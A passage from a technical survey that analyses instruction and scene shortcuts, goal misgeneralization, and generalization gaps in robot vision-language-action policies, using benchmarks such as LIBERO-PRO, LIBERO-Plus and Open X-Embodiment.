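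π0.5 mostly took the instruction shortcut, but it also reached the moved target in 42 of 200 Position episodes. In 14 of those, the target had moved to the suite's other training place, where the arm might have gone out of habit. A stricter count leaves 28. π0.5 evidently finds the named object some of the time. When the request changed instead, it reached the right object in only two episodes and fell back on the scene's usual place in 36, so a single policy can show both shortcuts.

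All six models learned from LIBERO demonstrations, in which both the scene and the instruction predict the movement. The cue each model came to rely on must therefore depend on something else, such as its architecture or earlier training. The three that rely on the instruction are closely related, so they provide weaker evidence than three unrelated models would.

An average success rate can make the instruction shortcut look weaker than it is. π0 succeeded in 9.4% of episodes across the Object suite's ten Task requests, but all of those successes came from one request, for the alphabet soup. It completed that request in 94% of trials and never completed any of the other nine. Judging by the criteria Zhang and colleagues used to select their scenes, the soup was in the same place as in training.

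A low Position score doesn't always indicate either shortcut. On the Spatial suite, five of the six models first closed on the requested bowl in at least 85% of Position episodes. SmolVLA still completed no tasks there, and π0 completed 8.4%. Most of those failures came after the arm reached the right object.

### How far the object has moved

How far an object is moved strongly affects whether the policy reaches for it. In the Goal scene, Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a box of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new spots each and left the old places empty. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the target.

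| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

In a similar test on the Object suite, whether π0.5 reached an object at a given spot varied with how close the spot was to that object's training place. This is evidence against the explanation that the arm never learned to grasp at the more distant spots. Five of the suite's objects share one training place and the other five share a second. At a test spot 11 cm from the first group's training place and 32 cm from the second group's, π0.5 closed on each object from the first group in all ten trials and never on any object from the second. At a spot close to the second group's training place, it reached that group's objects in 50% to 100% of trials and the first group's in none.

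So the arm could reach both spots, and it could grasp all ten objects when they were in their training positions. Which spot it went to depended on where the object named in the instruction had been during training.

### A lookup that fits the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues call this failure "instruction-action binding", and they describe it by contrasting two idealized policies. For an action a, an observation o and an instruction l, a grounded policy has the form

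π_ground(a | o, l) = π(a | g(o, r(l)))

Here r(l) is the thing the instruction refers to, and g finds it in the current scene. If the mug moves, the output of g changes and so does the action. The alternative is a lookup policy:

π_lookup(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l)), with k(l) = argmin_j d(f(l), f(l_j))

The function f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and k(l) picks the demonstrated instruction l_j closest to the new one. The policy then carries out the movement that went with l_j. After training on "fetch the red mug" and "fetch the bowl", it might match "get me the mug" to "fetch the red mug" and repeat its leftward movement, which works only as long as the mug stays on the left.

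Ordinary training can produce either policy. A flow-matching network trained with a squared error does best by predicting the average velocity A − ε (movement minus noise) given everything it receives. If each instruction always came with nearly the same movement, then

E[A − ε | A^τ, o, l] ≈ E[A − ε | A^τ, k(l)]

where A^τ is the mixture of movement and noise. The right-hand side leaves out the observation, so a network can achieve a low training error without working out where the object is. Chen and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. With the number of training steps fixed, they increased the data from a quarter of LIBERO's demonstrations to all of them, and every Position and Task score remained at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

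The argument shows that a policy could fit the data with a lookup, but training doesn't always produce one. Within LIBERO, for example, OpenVLA-OFT responds to the scene instead.

The model predicts which changes should cause trouble. A nuisance change leaves the required action the same, while a counterfactual change, such as an instruction to do something else, requires a different action. Chen and colleagues give each change two binary values. Δk is 1 if the lookup selects a different demonstrated behaviour, and Δa is 1 if success requires a different action.

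| Change | Δk | Δa | Type | What a lookup policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0 | 0 | Nuisance | Repeats a movement that still works |
| Object | 0 | 0 | Nuisance | Repeats a movement that usually still works |
| Position | 0 | 1 | Counterfactual | Goes to the old place |
| Task | 0 or 1 | 1 | Counterfactual | Does the old task or another demonstrated one |

The corrected scores fit this division. Within every suite, both models did better on each nuisance change than on either counterfactual one. A single robustness score that averages all four changes would hide the difference. But the scores also fit the scene shortcut, because a policy that recognizes the scene would still succeed after rewording and fail when objects move, so the arm's behavior when it fails is more informative.

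### What the arm does instead

Chen and colleagues made 381 test episodes with targeted changes and ran π0.5 on them. An annotator then compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks. In 69% of episodes, the arm followed a familiar behaviour when it should have done something new. It completed or nearly completed the changed task in 27%, and moved with no recognizable aim in only 4%.

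The table shows a selection of the changes, with the number of episodes for each outcome.

| Change | Episodes | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Correct or nearly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
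| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target shifted by 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| All 381 (including 5 mixtures of tasks) | 381 | 200 | 59 | 101 | 16 |

The 69% total counts episodes labelled "retrieval-like", which describes how the movement looked, not the mechanism behind it. A second annotator labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like. The familiar behaviour could still be correct in two kinds of test, the 10 cm shift and some rewordings of the object's location. Without these, the retrieval-like share rises to 87% of 291 episodes. GR00T N1.7 gave similar results on the same 381 tests, with 73% retrieval-like, 14% correct or nearly correct, and 13% collapse.

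The 59 episodes in which π0.5 did another demonstrated task are the clearest sign of the instruction shortcut. Most come from the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the arm switched to a different familiar task in 21 of 30 episodes, which would be unlikely if the policy ignored the words.

The 200 episodes in which the policy repeated the original task are harder to interpret. Under the lookup model, it did so because the altered sentence was still closest to the original instruction. But in the Spatial suite each arrangement of objects normally comes with one task, so the scene shortcut would also explain why the arm used the old destination in all 30 episodes. The lookup model can fit either outcome after the fact, because it allows a Task change to alter the retrieved behaviour or leave it the same.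 The 69% therefore measures how often the policy repeated familiar behaviour instead of following the altered instruction, and it includes cases that either shortcut could explain.

In a few episodes where the modified instruction involved two objects, π0.5 completed a segment from one demonstrated task and then began a segment from another, without performing the requested combination.

### Why this is not replay of fixed coordinates

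When Chen and colleagues moved π0.5's target by 10 cm and left everything else alone, the arm adjusted and did the task correctly or nearly so in 25 of 30 episodes. Replaying the recorded coordinates would have closed the gripper 10 cm from the target. So π0.5 does not just repeat the same arm positions whatever is in front of it, although Zhou and colleagues' description of rote action sequences suggests that it would.

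In nine further episodes, Chen and colleagues combined this shift with a swap. They exchanged the requested object with another one, then moved the other object 10 cm from where the requested object had been in training, keeping the instruction the same. In all nine, the arm went for the wrong object and followed it smoothly to its shifted position. The policy was using the camera images to guide the grasp, but not to decide which object to grasp.

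Zhang and colleagues' distance tests fit the same explanation. The instruction brings the arm to a familiar region, and visual feedback then corrects the movement towards whatever is close by. An object that has moved 10 or 15 cm may still be near enough for the arm to reach it this way. At 40 cm it is too far away, and the correction may instead guide the arm to an object that is now near the old place, helping it complete the wrong task.

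This correction varies between policies. OpenVLA-OFT rarely reached a Goal target that had moved even 13 to 19 cm, so it could be doing something closer to fixed replay. The nine episodes are also a small sample from a single policy.

The distinction affects whether "goal misgeneralization" is a fair description. An arm that changes its path to pick up whatever stands near the soup's old place resembles the policy that walked to the goal's former location in Langosco and colleagues' grid. That policy counted as goal-directed. The arm's apparent goal is something like "take the object in the soup's usual place".

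A competing explanation is that the arm mistakes the object for the soup because it stands where the soup normally does. Zhou and colleagues show an arm grasping at empty air, where there was no object to misidentify. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it is a single illustrated case.

### Conflicting results for π0.5

Zhang and colleagues' results for π0.5 conflict with Jiang and colleagues'. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object trials, π0.5 approached the scene's original object 86.5% of the time when asked for another, which suggests the scene shortcut. In Zhang and colleagues' Task test, it first closed its gripper at the place of the scene's usual target in only 18% of episodes and at the requested object's training place in 78.5%, which suggests the instruction shortcut. The wording cannot explain the conflict, because both groups used the same sentence pattern.

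Shared training places might explain part of the conflict. If the requested object and the scene's original object have the same training place, the instruction shortcut leads the arm straight to the original object, and the trial looks like a scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, but Jiang and colleagues did not. The distances in Zhang and colleagues' Object tests divide the ten objects into two groups:

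- alphabet soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding
- cream cheese, salad dressing, BBQ sauce, tomato sauce and orange juice

Jiang and colleagues list ten scenes with five alternative requests each. In every scene, two alternatives come from the same group as the original object, so in 20 of the 50 requests the alternative and the original object share a training place.

If the trials were spread evenly over the requests, this overlap could account for at most 40 of the 86.5 percentage points. The other 46.5 points would come from the 60% of trials in which the training places differ. π0.5 would then have gone for the original object in at least 77.5% of those trials, compared with 18% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

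The two results also conflict on how often π0.5 ended up at a third object, neither the original nor the requested one. Jiang and colleagues found that it approached the requested object in 13.0% of trials and the original object in 86.5%, which leaves only 0.5% for everything else. In Zhang and colleagues' test, most first gripper closures were at a place occupied by a third object. If π0.5 had behaved the same way in Jiang and colleagues' trials, many more of them should have ended at a third object.

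The two groups agree on how rarely π0.5 reaches the requested object. Zhang and colleagues also measured 13.0% across all ten of LIBERO-PRO's Task requests for the Object suite. The groups disagree about where the arm goes the rest of the time. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 touched the usual object in 68.8% of trials on the same suite. That figure is closer to Jiang and colleagues' result, but it too could include requests with shared training places.

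Differences in method may partly explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used five selected pairs of scene and request and recorded the first gripper closure, while Jiang and colleagues used a wider set and recorded committed approaches. The fine-tuned versions of π0.5 may also have differed. No one has shown that any of these differences produces a gap this large, so the conflict remains unresolved. To test whether the choice of scenes is responsible, researchers could run one version of π0.5 on all 50 requests and record which object it first closes on and which object occupied that place during training.

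## Changing one feature of the scene at a time

Moving the target and leaving everything else alone is one case of a more general method. Roboticists list the features of a setting that could change, such as the lighting, the camera position or the texture of the table, and call each one a factor of variation. They test a trained policy in familiar conditions, change one factor and test it again. The fall in success is the generalization gap:

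gap_F = P_T − P_F

P_T is the success rate in the training conditions and P_F is the rate after a change to factor F.

A gap shows what a policy is sensitive to, but a policy with the wrong goal may have no gap. Suppose the mug-fetching arm has learned to "go left". If only the lighting or wallpaper changes, the mug is still on the left, so the arm still fetches it. The method exposes a wrong goal only when the change separates the target from the cue that the policy follows.

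### A ranking from a real robot

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the method in simulation and on a real robot. They built a simulated test bed with 19 tasks and 11 factors, and experimented with three of the tasks and seven of the factors. Their real robot had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, and they tested it on picking up six objects, including a Pepsi can and a water bottle.

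| Change on the real robot | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |
| New table texture and new background | 55.6% |
| New table texture and new distractors | 50.0% |

Each success rate for a single change comes from only 24 or 36 trials, so the order of the three mild changes could easily be due to chance. The difference between the mild and severe changes is much larger. Xie and colleagues covered the wall behind the scene and the table under the objects with the same patterned papers, so those two results are directly comparable. The paper lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points on the wall and 39 on the table.

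The simulated tasks gave a similar ranking, with table texture and camera position among the harder factors. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions. Unlike with the real robot, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distractors. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the real recordings already contained many backgrounds. Those recordings came from only three tables and a single head angle, which fits the large losses for table texture and camera angle. In simulation, increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest gap from 0.4 to less than 0.1, so the ranking partly reflects what the training data held constant.

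### Longer lists of changes

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, extended the list to 14 factors across 20 simulated tasks, adding physical properties such as friction and mass. They assume that each change alters what the robot observes, x, but not the correct action y for a given observation:

p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train), p(y_test | x_test) = p(y_train | x_train)

All 14 factors are nuisance changes in the terms used for the LIBERO-PRO tests. Across five systems, success rates fell by 30% to 50% when one factor changed and by at least 75% when all of them changed at once.

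Part of such a fall may come from harder tasks rather than poor generalization. PerAct, a policy that divides the scene into a three-dimensional grid, lost 28.1 percentage points in scenes with all the changes. When Pumacay and colleagues trained it on such scenes, it recovered only 21.1 of those points, and they concluded that the changes also make the tasks harder. A gap can therefore overstate how much a policy depends on its training conditions, unless the experimenters also test a policy trained in the new conditions.

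Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to VLAs in *LIBERO-Plus*. They made seven kinds of change to LIBERO's scenes and kept 10,030 variants, after discarding tasks that nearly every model solved. Each policy got one attempt per variant. The table gives success rates in percent. "Starting pose" means the arm's initial joint angles, and "layout" means extra objects or a displaced target.

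| Policy | Plain LIBERO | Starting pose | Camera | Layout | Rewording | Image noise | Background | Light | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 15.2 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 38.7 | 10.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 49.9 | 93.6 | 76.8 | 55.8 |
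| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 21.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 42.9 |

Changes to the camera and starting pose caused the largest losses. Xie and colleagues had left the starting pose out of their experiments because a user can usually fix it. New backgrounds caused the smallest losses on average, as they did on Xie and colleagues' real robot.

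OpenVLA-OFT's score for camera changes is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Fei and colleagues moved only the fixed camera, and the policy also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Without the wrist camera, the same design succeeded in 10.4% of the camera-change variants. In a separate test, they blacked out the fixed camera, and three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials using the wrist view.

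Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra recordings, which they made by replaying the original movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful attempts. The recordings included new camera angles but no new starting poses. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The benchmark sometimes changes the instruction along with the scene. According to *ELMO* (2026), the instruction for a variant with a new camera or starting pose can contain leftover text from the variant's file name. Unless testers remove this text, it may cause some of the drop in performance. *ELMO* restores the original instruction before testing.

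### When two features change together

A kitchen rarely differs from a laboratory in one respect only, so it matters whether the losses from separate changes add up. Xie and colleagues compared success under two changes, P_AB, with success under the harder of the two:

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

For 16 of the 21 pairs in simulation, the result was between −6% and 6%, so adding the milder change made little difference. Two of the other pairs, both involving distractors, were easier than the harder change alone. On the real robot, adding a new background or new distractors to a new table texture also barely altered success.

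Fei and colleagues got a different result with OpenVLA-OFT, running 2,000 trials for each pair of changes. By Xie and colleagues' measure, all 15 pairs were 18% to 51% worse than the harder of the two changes alone. Success was 57.3% with a new camera position, 39.1% with a new starting pose, and 19.1% with both.

Some additional loss is to be expected, since two unrelated changes will usually spoil different trials. If each change removed a fixed share of successes regardless of the other, the joint success rate would be

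s_AB = s_A × s_B / s_0

where s_0 is the rate without changes. Take a new background, with 85.75% success, and a new camera position, with 57.3%. Using 97.1% for s_0, the formula predicts 50.6%, but the policy succeeded in 37.7% of trials. Every pair fell short of its prediction in this way. Fei and colleagues' own statistical test, which makes an equivalent comparison, found a significant interaction for 12 of the 15 pairs.

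The difference may come from the training data. Xie and colleagues trained on recordings in which the factors varied, while LIBERO's demonstrations hold most of them constant. The policies and test scenes also differ, which could explain it too. Either way, a policy that works under each change separately may fail when the changes are combined.

### Why rewording seems harmless

Rewording the instructions caused an average loss of 25 percentage points in Fei and colleagues' first round of tests, the second-smallest in that round. Some of the new instructions are quite odd, such as one that asks the robot to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the stove rather than push the plate.

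The researchers considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's good results: the policy might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They thought keywords unlikely because replacing object names with descriptions did little harm to performance. To decide between the other two explanations, they removed the instruction, and success on the Object suite barely changed.

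This agrees with the instruction-free results that Fang and colleagues later obtained for the same policy, except that Fei and colleagues report a large loss only on LIBERO's long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found by far the largest loss on the Goal suite.

Next, Fei and colleagues changed the goal by naming a different object from the same scene in the instruction and changing the success condition to match. They left everything else as it was. Success fell nearly to zero on the Object suite. In the episodes they illustrate, the robot still carried out the scene's original task. A policy asked for the butter picked up the alphabet soup, and a policy asked for the tomato sauce picked up the butter.

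These episodes also help to distinguish the two shortcuts. Both shortcuts fit the first example, because the soup and the butter share a training place, so an arm following the instruction shortcut would also have ended up at the soup. The butter and the tomato sauce have different training places, as do the pairs in two other illustrated cases, where the arm fetched chocolate pudding instead of salad dressing and cream cheese instead of milk. In those three cases, the instruction shortcut would have taken the arm elsewhere, so the scene shortcut is the better explanation. However, these are selected examples, and Fei and colleagues don't report how often the arm went to each place.

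The rewording scores for each suite support the same conclusion. Seven of the ten policies did worst on the Goal suite, where the scene does not identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of reworded trials on the Object suite and 53.2% on the Goal suite. If it had been following the reworded instructions, it should have done well on both.

A policy will pass a rewording test whether it understands both sentences or ignores them. The test is therefore informative only when paired with one such as goal replacement, in which the new words require a different action.

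### Scores in late 2026

LIBERO-Plus scores have risen considerably since the first tests. For policies trained only on the original LIBERO data, *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%, *CIALLO* (2026) reports 80.8%, and *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports 80.2% for its world-action model, PatchWAM. Training on altered scenes raised PatchWAM's score to 91.8%, but that score measures performance on kinds of change that were included in its training.

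*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own world-action model without such practice, and 85.7% for π0.5. However, the total for its own model does not match the model's seven category scores, which average 82.8% when weighted by the number of variants in each category. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, which is almost exactly the published total and puts π0.5 ahead.

The hardest factor now depends on the policy. X-VLA succeeds in 89.7% of variants with a new starting pose but 23.4% of those with a new camera position. The model in *ΔWAM* scores 96.2% on starting pose but 58.4% on layout, which was one of the milder changes for most of the original policies. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scores 69.2% overall but 77.2% on camera changes.

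*ΔWAM* lists two very different sets of scores for the same model, π0, one from the original benchmark and one from a rerun. Success in the rerun is 61.0% rather than 13.8% under camera changes, and 40.8% rather than 6.0% from new starting poses. Such large differences between two runs of one design make it risky to attribute a weakness to the architecture.

The higher totals also do not show that policies now pursue the requested goal, because none of the seven changes replaces the requested task with a different one. π0.5 scores 85.6% when the instructions are reworded, but it usually did the scene's original task when Jiang and colleagues asked for another object. The two tests probably used different versions of π0.5, but a policy that mostly ignores the instructions could produce both results.

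### Colour, look-alikes and objects on the way

Changing an object's colour seems a direct way to test whether a policy has learned to fetch the object or just its colour. Pumacay and colleagues did this on a real robot arm with 3D-printed objects. Changing the colour of the object the robot had to handle reduced success by 82.6%, while changing its size did not reduce success.

When Pumacay and colleagues examined individual episodes, they found that the new colour often prevented PerAct from predicting the right position and angle for the grasp. This looks more like a capability failure than a goal based on colour, which the fall in performance alone might suggest. To reveal a wrong goal, the scene also needs to contain an alternative target, such as a different object in the old colour.

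In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives of this kind in simulation, with π0.5 controlling an arm and a five-fingered hand. In one setting, the target is outside the wrist camera's view while another object is inside it. In another, a similar object stands near the target. In the third, an unrelated object lies along the arm's path. Each test scene has a control scene with the target in the same position and the other object removed.

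| Setting | Reached the target, other object absent | Reached the target first, other object present |
|---|---|---|
| Target outside the wrist camera's view, another object inside it | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Look-alike near the target | 29 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Another object on the way | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

In the control scenes, π0.5 reached the target every time, even though the target was outside the wrist camera's view and no other object was present. It therefore did not need to see the target through that camera, and the failures in the top two rows began when another object was added. The wrist camera makes OpenVLA-OFT less sensitive to changes to the fixed camera, but it may also provide a misleading cue. An extra object anywhere in the scene might have the same effect, so confirming this would require a test with the other object outside the wrist camera's view.

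The look-alikes include a mango with a yellow cube, a green pepper with a green cube, and a tomato with a red cube. These pairs match in colour but differ clearly in shape, so confusing them would suggest that colour influences the policy more than shape does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not separate the results by pair, and the test also includes a mango with a potato. Fang and colleagues used drink cans that share a shape and differ only in their printing, and π0.5 almost always attempted the requested can. A policy that relied mainly on colour could produce both results, but the robots and training data were different, and no single experiment varied colour and shape separately.

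The last row is harder to interpret. Even with nothing in the way, π0.5 reached the target in only 11 of 30 trials, so obstruction does not explain most of its failures there. The scoring rule adds to the difficulty because a trial fails as soon as the hand reaches a wrong object, even if it goes on to the target. Zhang, Yang and colleagues define reaching the target by distance, so a hand that passes too close to an object on its path could fail in the same way as one that tries to pick it up.

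On the real robot, π0.5 reached the target first in 9 of 16 trials with look-alikes and in 3 of 13 trials with another object on the way to the target. The real-robot tests had no control scenes, so these figures don't show how much the other object affected the results.

A policy can also learn to treat an object as a cue for what to do with it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, then asked them to rotate the banana. π0.5 and another policy, OTTER, performed almost perfectly on the trained pairs but failed to transfer the skill to the other object. Each object appeared with only one action in the demonstrations, so a policy could choose the movement from either the verb or the noun. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute the failure to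 such associations between skills and objects. An experimenter could confirm this in a given trial by checking whether the arm moved the banana backwards when told to rotate it.

### The arm's own position as a cue

Most policies receive both images and the arm's joint angles. If every demonstration begins in nearly the same pose and follows nearly the same path, the joint angles show how far the movement has progressed. A policy could then choose each action from the current angles and make little use of the target's position. For the mug-fetching arm, the rule "when the elbow is at this angle, keep moving left" would fit the recordings just as well as a rule based on where the mug is.

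π0 receives joint readings, and its success in Fei and colleagues' tests fell from 94.2% to 6.0% when the arm started in a new pose. UniVLA, which works from images and the instruction, still succeeded in 46.2% of such variants. This looks like evidence against joint readings until one adds two more policies. OpenVLA also works from images and words, and it succeeded in only 3.5%. *ΔWAM*'s model does take joint readings and has the highest score in its comparison, 96.2%. Joint readings are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure.

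The starting-pose test can't isolate the effect of joint readings, because moving the arm also changes the camera images and the path to the target. A policy that ignored its joint readings could still fail because the new path was unfamiliar. It would be better to train two versions of one policy on the same recordings, one with joint readings and one without, and start both from new poses. Another option is to falsify the readings while the arm stays where it is. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for differences in robot hardware, tests one change at a time, including noise in these readings. But random noise only tests whether a policy tolerates inaccurate readings. To find out whether the readings determine the destination, an experimenter would have to substitute readings from a different movement and see whether the arm changed course towards that movement's target.

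### Recording where the arm went

A success rate counts all failures equally. The failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate include an arm that misjudges the target's position after the camera moves, one that collides with an extra object, and one that mistakes a nearby object for the plate. Only the last arm goes to a wrong object, and Fei and colleagues describe even that as a recognition error.

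The most useful addition is a record of which object the hand reaches first. In the look-alike setting, Fast-WAM and π0.5 both reached the target first in 47% of trials, but π0.5 completed the task in 40% of all trials and Fast-WAM never did. The difference was in what happened after the hand reached the object, although the success rates alone would suggest that Fast-WAM was much worse at following the instruction.

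Experimenters also need to record whether the hand reached another object first or never reached anything. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count both as failures, and their published counts don't distinguish between them. In the wrist-camera setting, π0.5 missed the target in 19 of 30 trials. If the hand grasped the visible object in all 19, the policy was acting competently towards something other than the target. If it hovered between the two objects, the extra object had disrupted its behaviour without providing a new goal.

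If the hand went to another object, that object's identity and position matter too. An arm that grasps the red cube instead of the tomato might be responding to the colour or moving to a familiar position, and swapping the two objects would show which.

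## Misleading cues in pooled robot datasets

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in SIMPLER of three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection that pools recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, the policies went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge, one of the collection's sub-datasets, and the Coke task occurs only in another, RT-1. The training data covered both tasks, so a lack of demonstrations does not explain the failure.

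Pooling data from many laboratories can create scene shortcuts, even though the wider range of rooms, cameras and objects would seem to prevent them. Each laboratory has its own tasks, so the general look of its recordings can become a cue for the task. For example, if every recording with a certain countertop comes from a laboratory that was picking up cans, the countertop predicts that the task is to pick up a can.

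### What Open X-Embodiment combines

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories in *Open X-Embodiment*, with over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. To train one policy on several robots, they picked one camera view per dataset and converted every action to seven numbers, which control the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers can stand for positions in one dataset and velocities in another, so the same seven numbers can move two robots very differently.

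A policy trained on such data benefits from recognizing the sub-dataset, because the correct outputs depend on which robot it is controlling. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) found something similar in policies trained on two sources of data at once. A small classifier could tell the sources apart from the policy's internal features with almost 100% accuracy, and a training penalty that pushed the two sets of features together made the policies worse. Removing all information about a recording's source would therefore be a mistake, but keeping it creates a problem because it also predicts the task.

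Pooling has clear benefits. O'Neill and colleagues trained a 55-billion-parameter model, RT-2-X, on data from nine robot arms and tested it on Google's robot, using skills and objects that appeared in Bridge but not in that robot's own recordings. It succeeded in 75.8% of trials, against 27.3% for a model trained only on the robot's own data. When Bridge was left out of the training data, the rate was 42.8%. Unlike in the spoon test, the robot carried out tasks from another laboratory's sub-dataset. The result depended heavily on the model. A 5-billion-parameter version that worked from single images succeeded in only 14.5% of trials. In a separate test with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, pooling made almost no difference (61% with it and 62% without).

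### How similar the sub-datasets are

Xing and colleagues measured the variety in 27 sub-datasets that developers often use for training. They took the first image of each episode and used two pretrained vision models to turn it into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. For two such lists x and x′ drawn at random from a sub-dataset D, they define

S_diversity(D) = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)]

E is the average over pairs, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, the value used in the main comparison, an identical pair contributes 1 to the average, a pair at a squared distance of 0.1 contributes 0.14, and a pair at 0.5 contributes almost nothing. The score therefore depends mostly on near-duplicates. If one pair in ten is identical and the others are far apart, the diversity is about 10.

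The second measure, disparity, compares images from different sub-datasets. For m sub-datasets,

S_disparity = m(m − 1) / Σ_{i≠j} E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)], with x from D_i and x′ from D_j.

It is high when images from different sub-datasets are rarely alike.

Every robot sub-dataset was much less diverse than ordinary photograph collections such as ImageNet. Even *DROID* (2024), whose collectors deliberately varied the set-up and recorded 564 scenes from 1,417 camera viewpoints, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The disparity results depended on t, which sets how strict the standard of similarity is. On a loose standard, robot sub-datasets resembled each other more than photograph collections do, but on a strict one they resembled each other less. Xing and colleagues explain that nearly all the recordings show indoor tabletops, which limits how different they can be, but that two laboratories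 almost never produce closely matching images.

The instructions hardly overlap either. Of about 182,000 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and 96% of pairs of sub-datasets share no tasks. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. The wording is still fairly similar across laboratories because many tasks involve picking something up and putting it somewhere.

These comparisons do not establish how much variety a robot needs, since a policy for kitchens does not need ImageNet's range of animals. Datasets are also distinguishable outside robotics. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that networks can identify which photograph collection an image came from, even after the experimenters add noise or blur. The robot data is risky because it combines recognizable sources with few tasks per source.

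### How separation creates a cue

Xing and colleagues divide everything that shapes an observation x into two groups. The task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, determine the correct action y. The task-irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and background, do not:

p(y | u, v) = p(y | u)

They define shortcut learning as any case where the policy's output still depends on v, so that π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u). It can arise when u and v are not independent in the training data:

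p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v)

This definition also covers capability failures, such as an arm that fumbles when the camera moves.

To measure the dependence, they use normalized mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

As in Lian and colleagues' formula, H is uncertainty and I is shared information, both in bits. Ī is 0 if the two variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

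Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each one. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from and nothing more about the task, so I is exactly 1 bit. The uncertainty about u is the average uncertainty within the two sub-datasets plus 1 bit for not knowing which one it is, and the same goes for v. Adding these up gives

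Ī = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

C is the total diversity within the sub-datasets. In the table, all tasks and viewpoints are equally common.

| Contents of each sub-dataset | C | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one viewpoint | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two tasks, two viewpoints | 4 bits | 0.5 |
| Four tasks, four viewpoints | 8 bits | 0.33 |

The viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task in every row, so diversity leaves the cue in place but makes it less sufficient on its own. In the last row, the viewpoint narrows eight tasks to four, so a policy that used only the viewpoint would choose correctly a quarter of the time.

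That benefit comes from the variety of tasks. With one task and four viewpoints in each sub-dataset, C is again 4 and Ī is 0.5, but every viewpoint still identifies the task with certainty. A lower Ī therefore doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is less useful.

By the same reasoning, if a collection has m equal sub-datasets with nothing in common, the viewpoint provides log₂ m bits of information about the task. If each sub-dataset has four tasks and four viewpoints, Ī rises from 0.33 with two sub-datasets to about 0.70 with 27. This supports Xing and colleagues' warning that adding similarly fragmented data can worsen generalization.

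### When sub-datasets overlap

If two sub-datasets have some tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues give an upper limit:

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − C_interleave)

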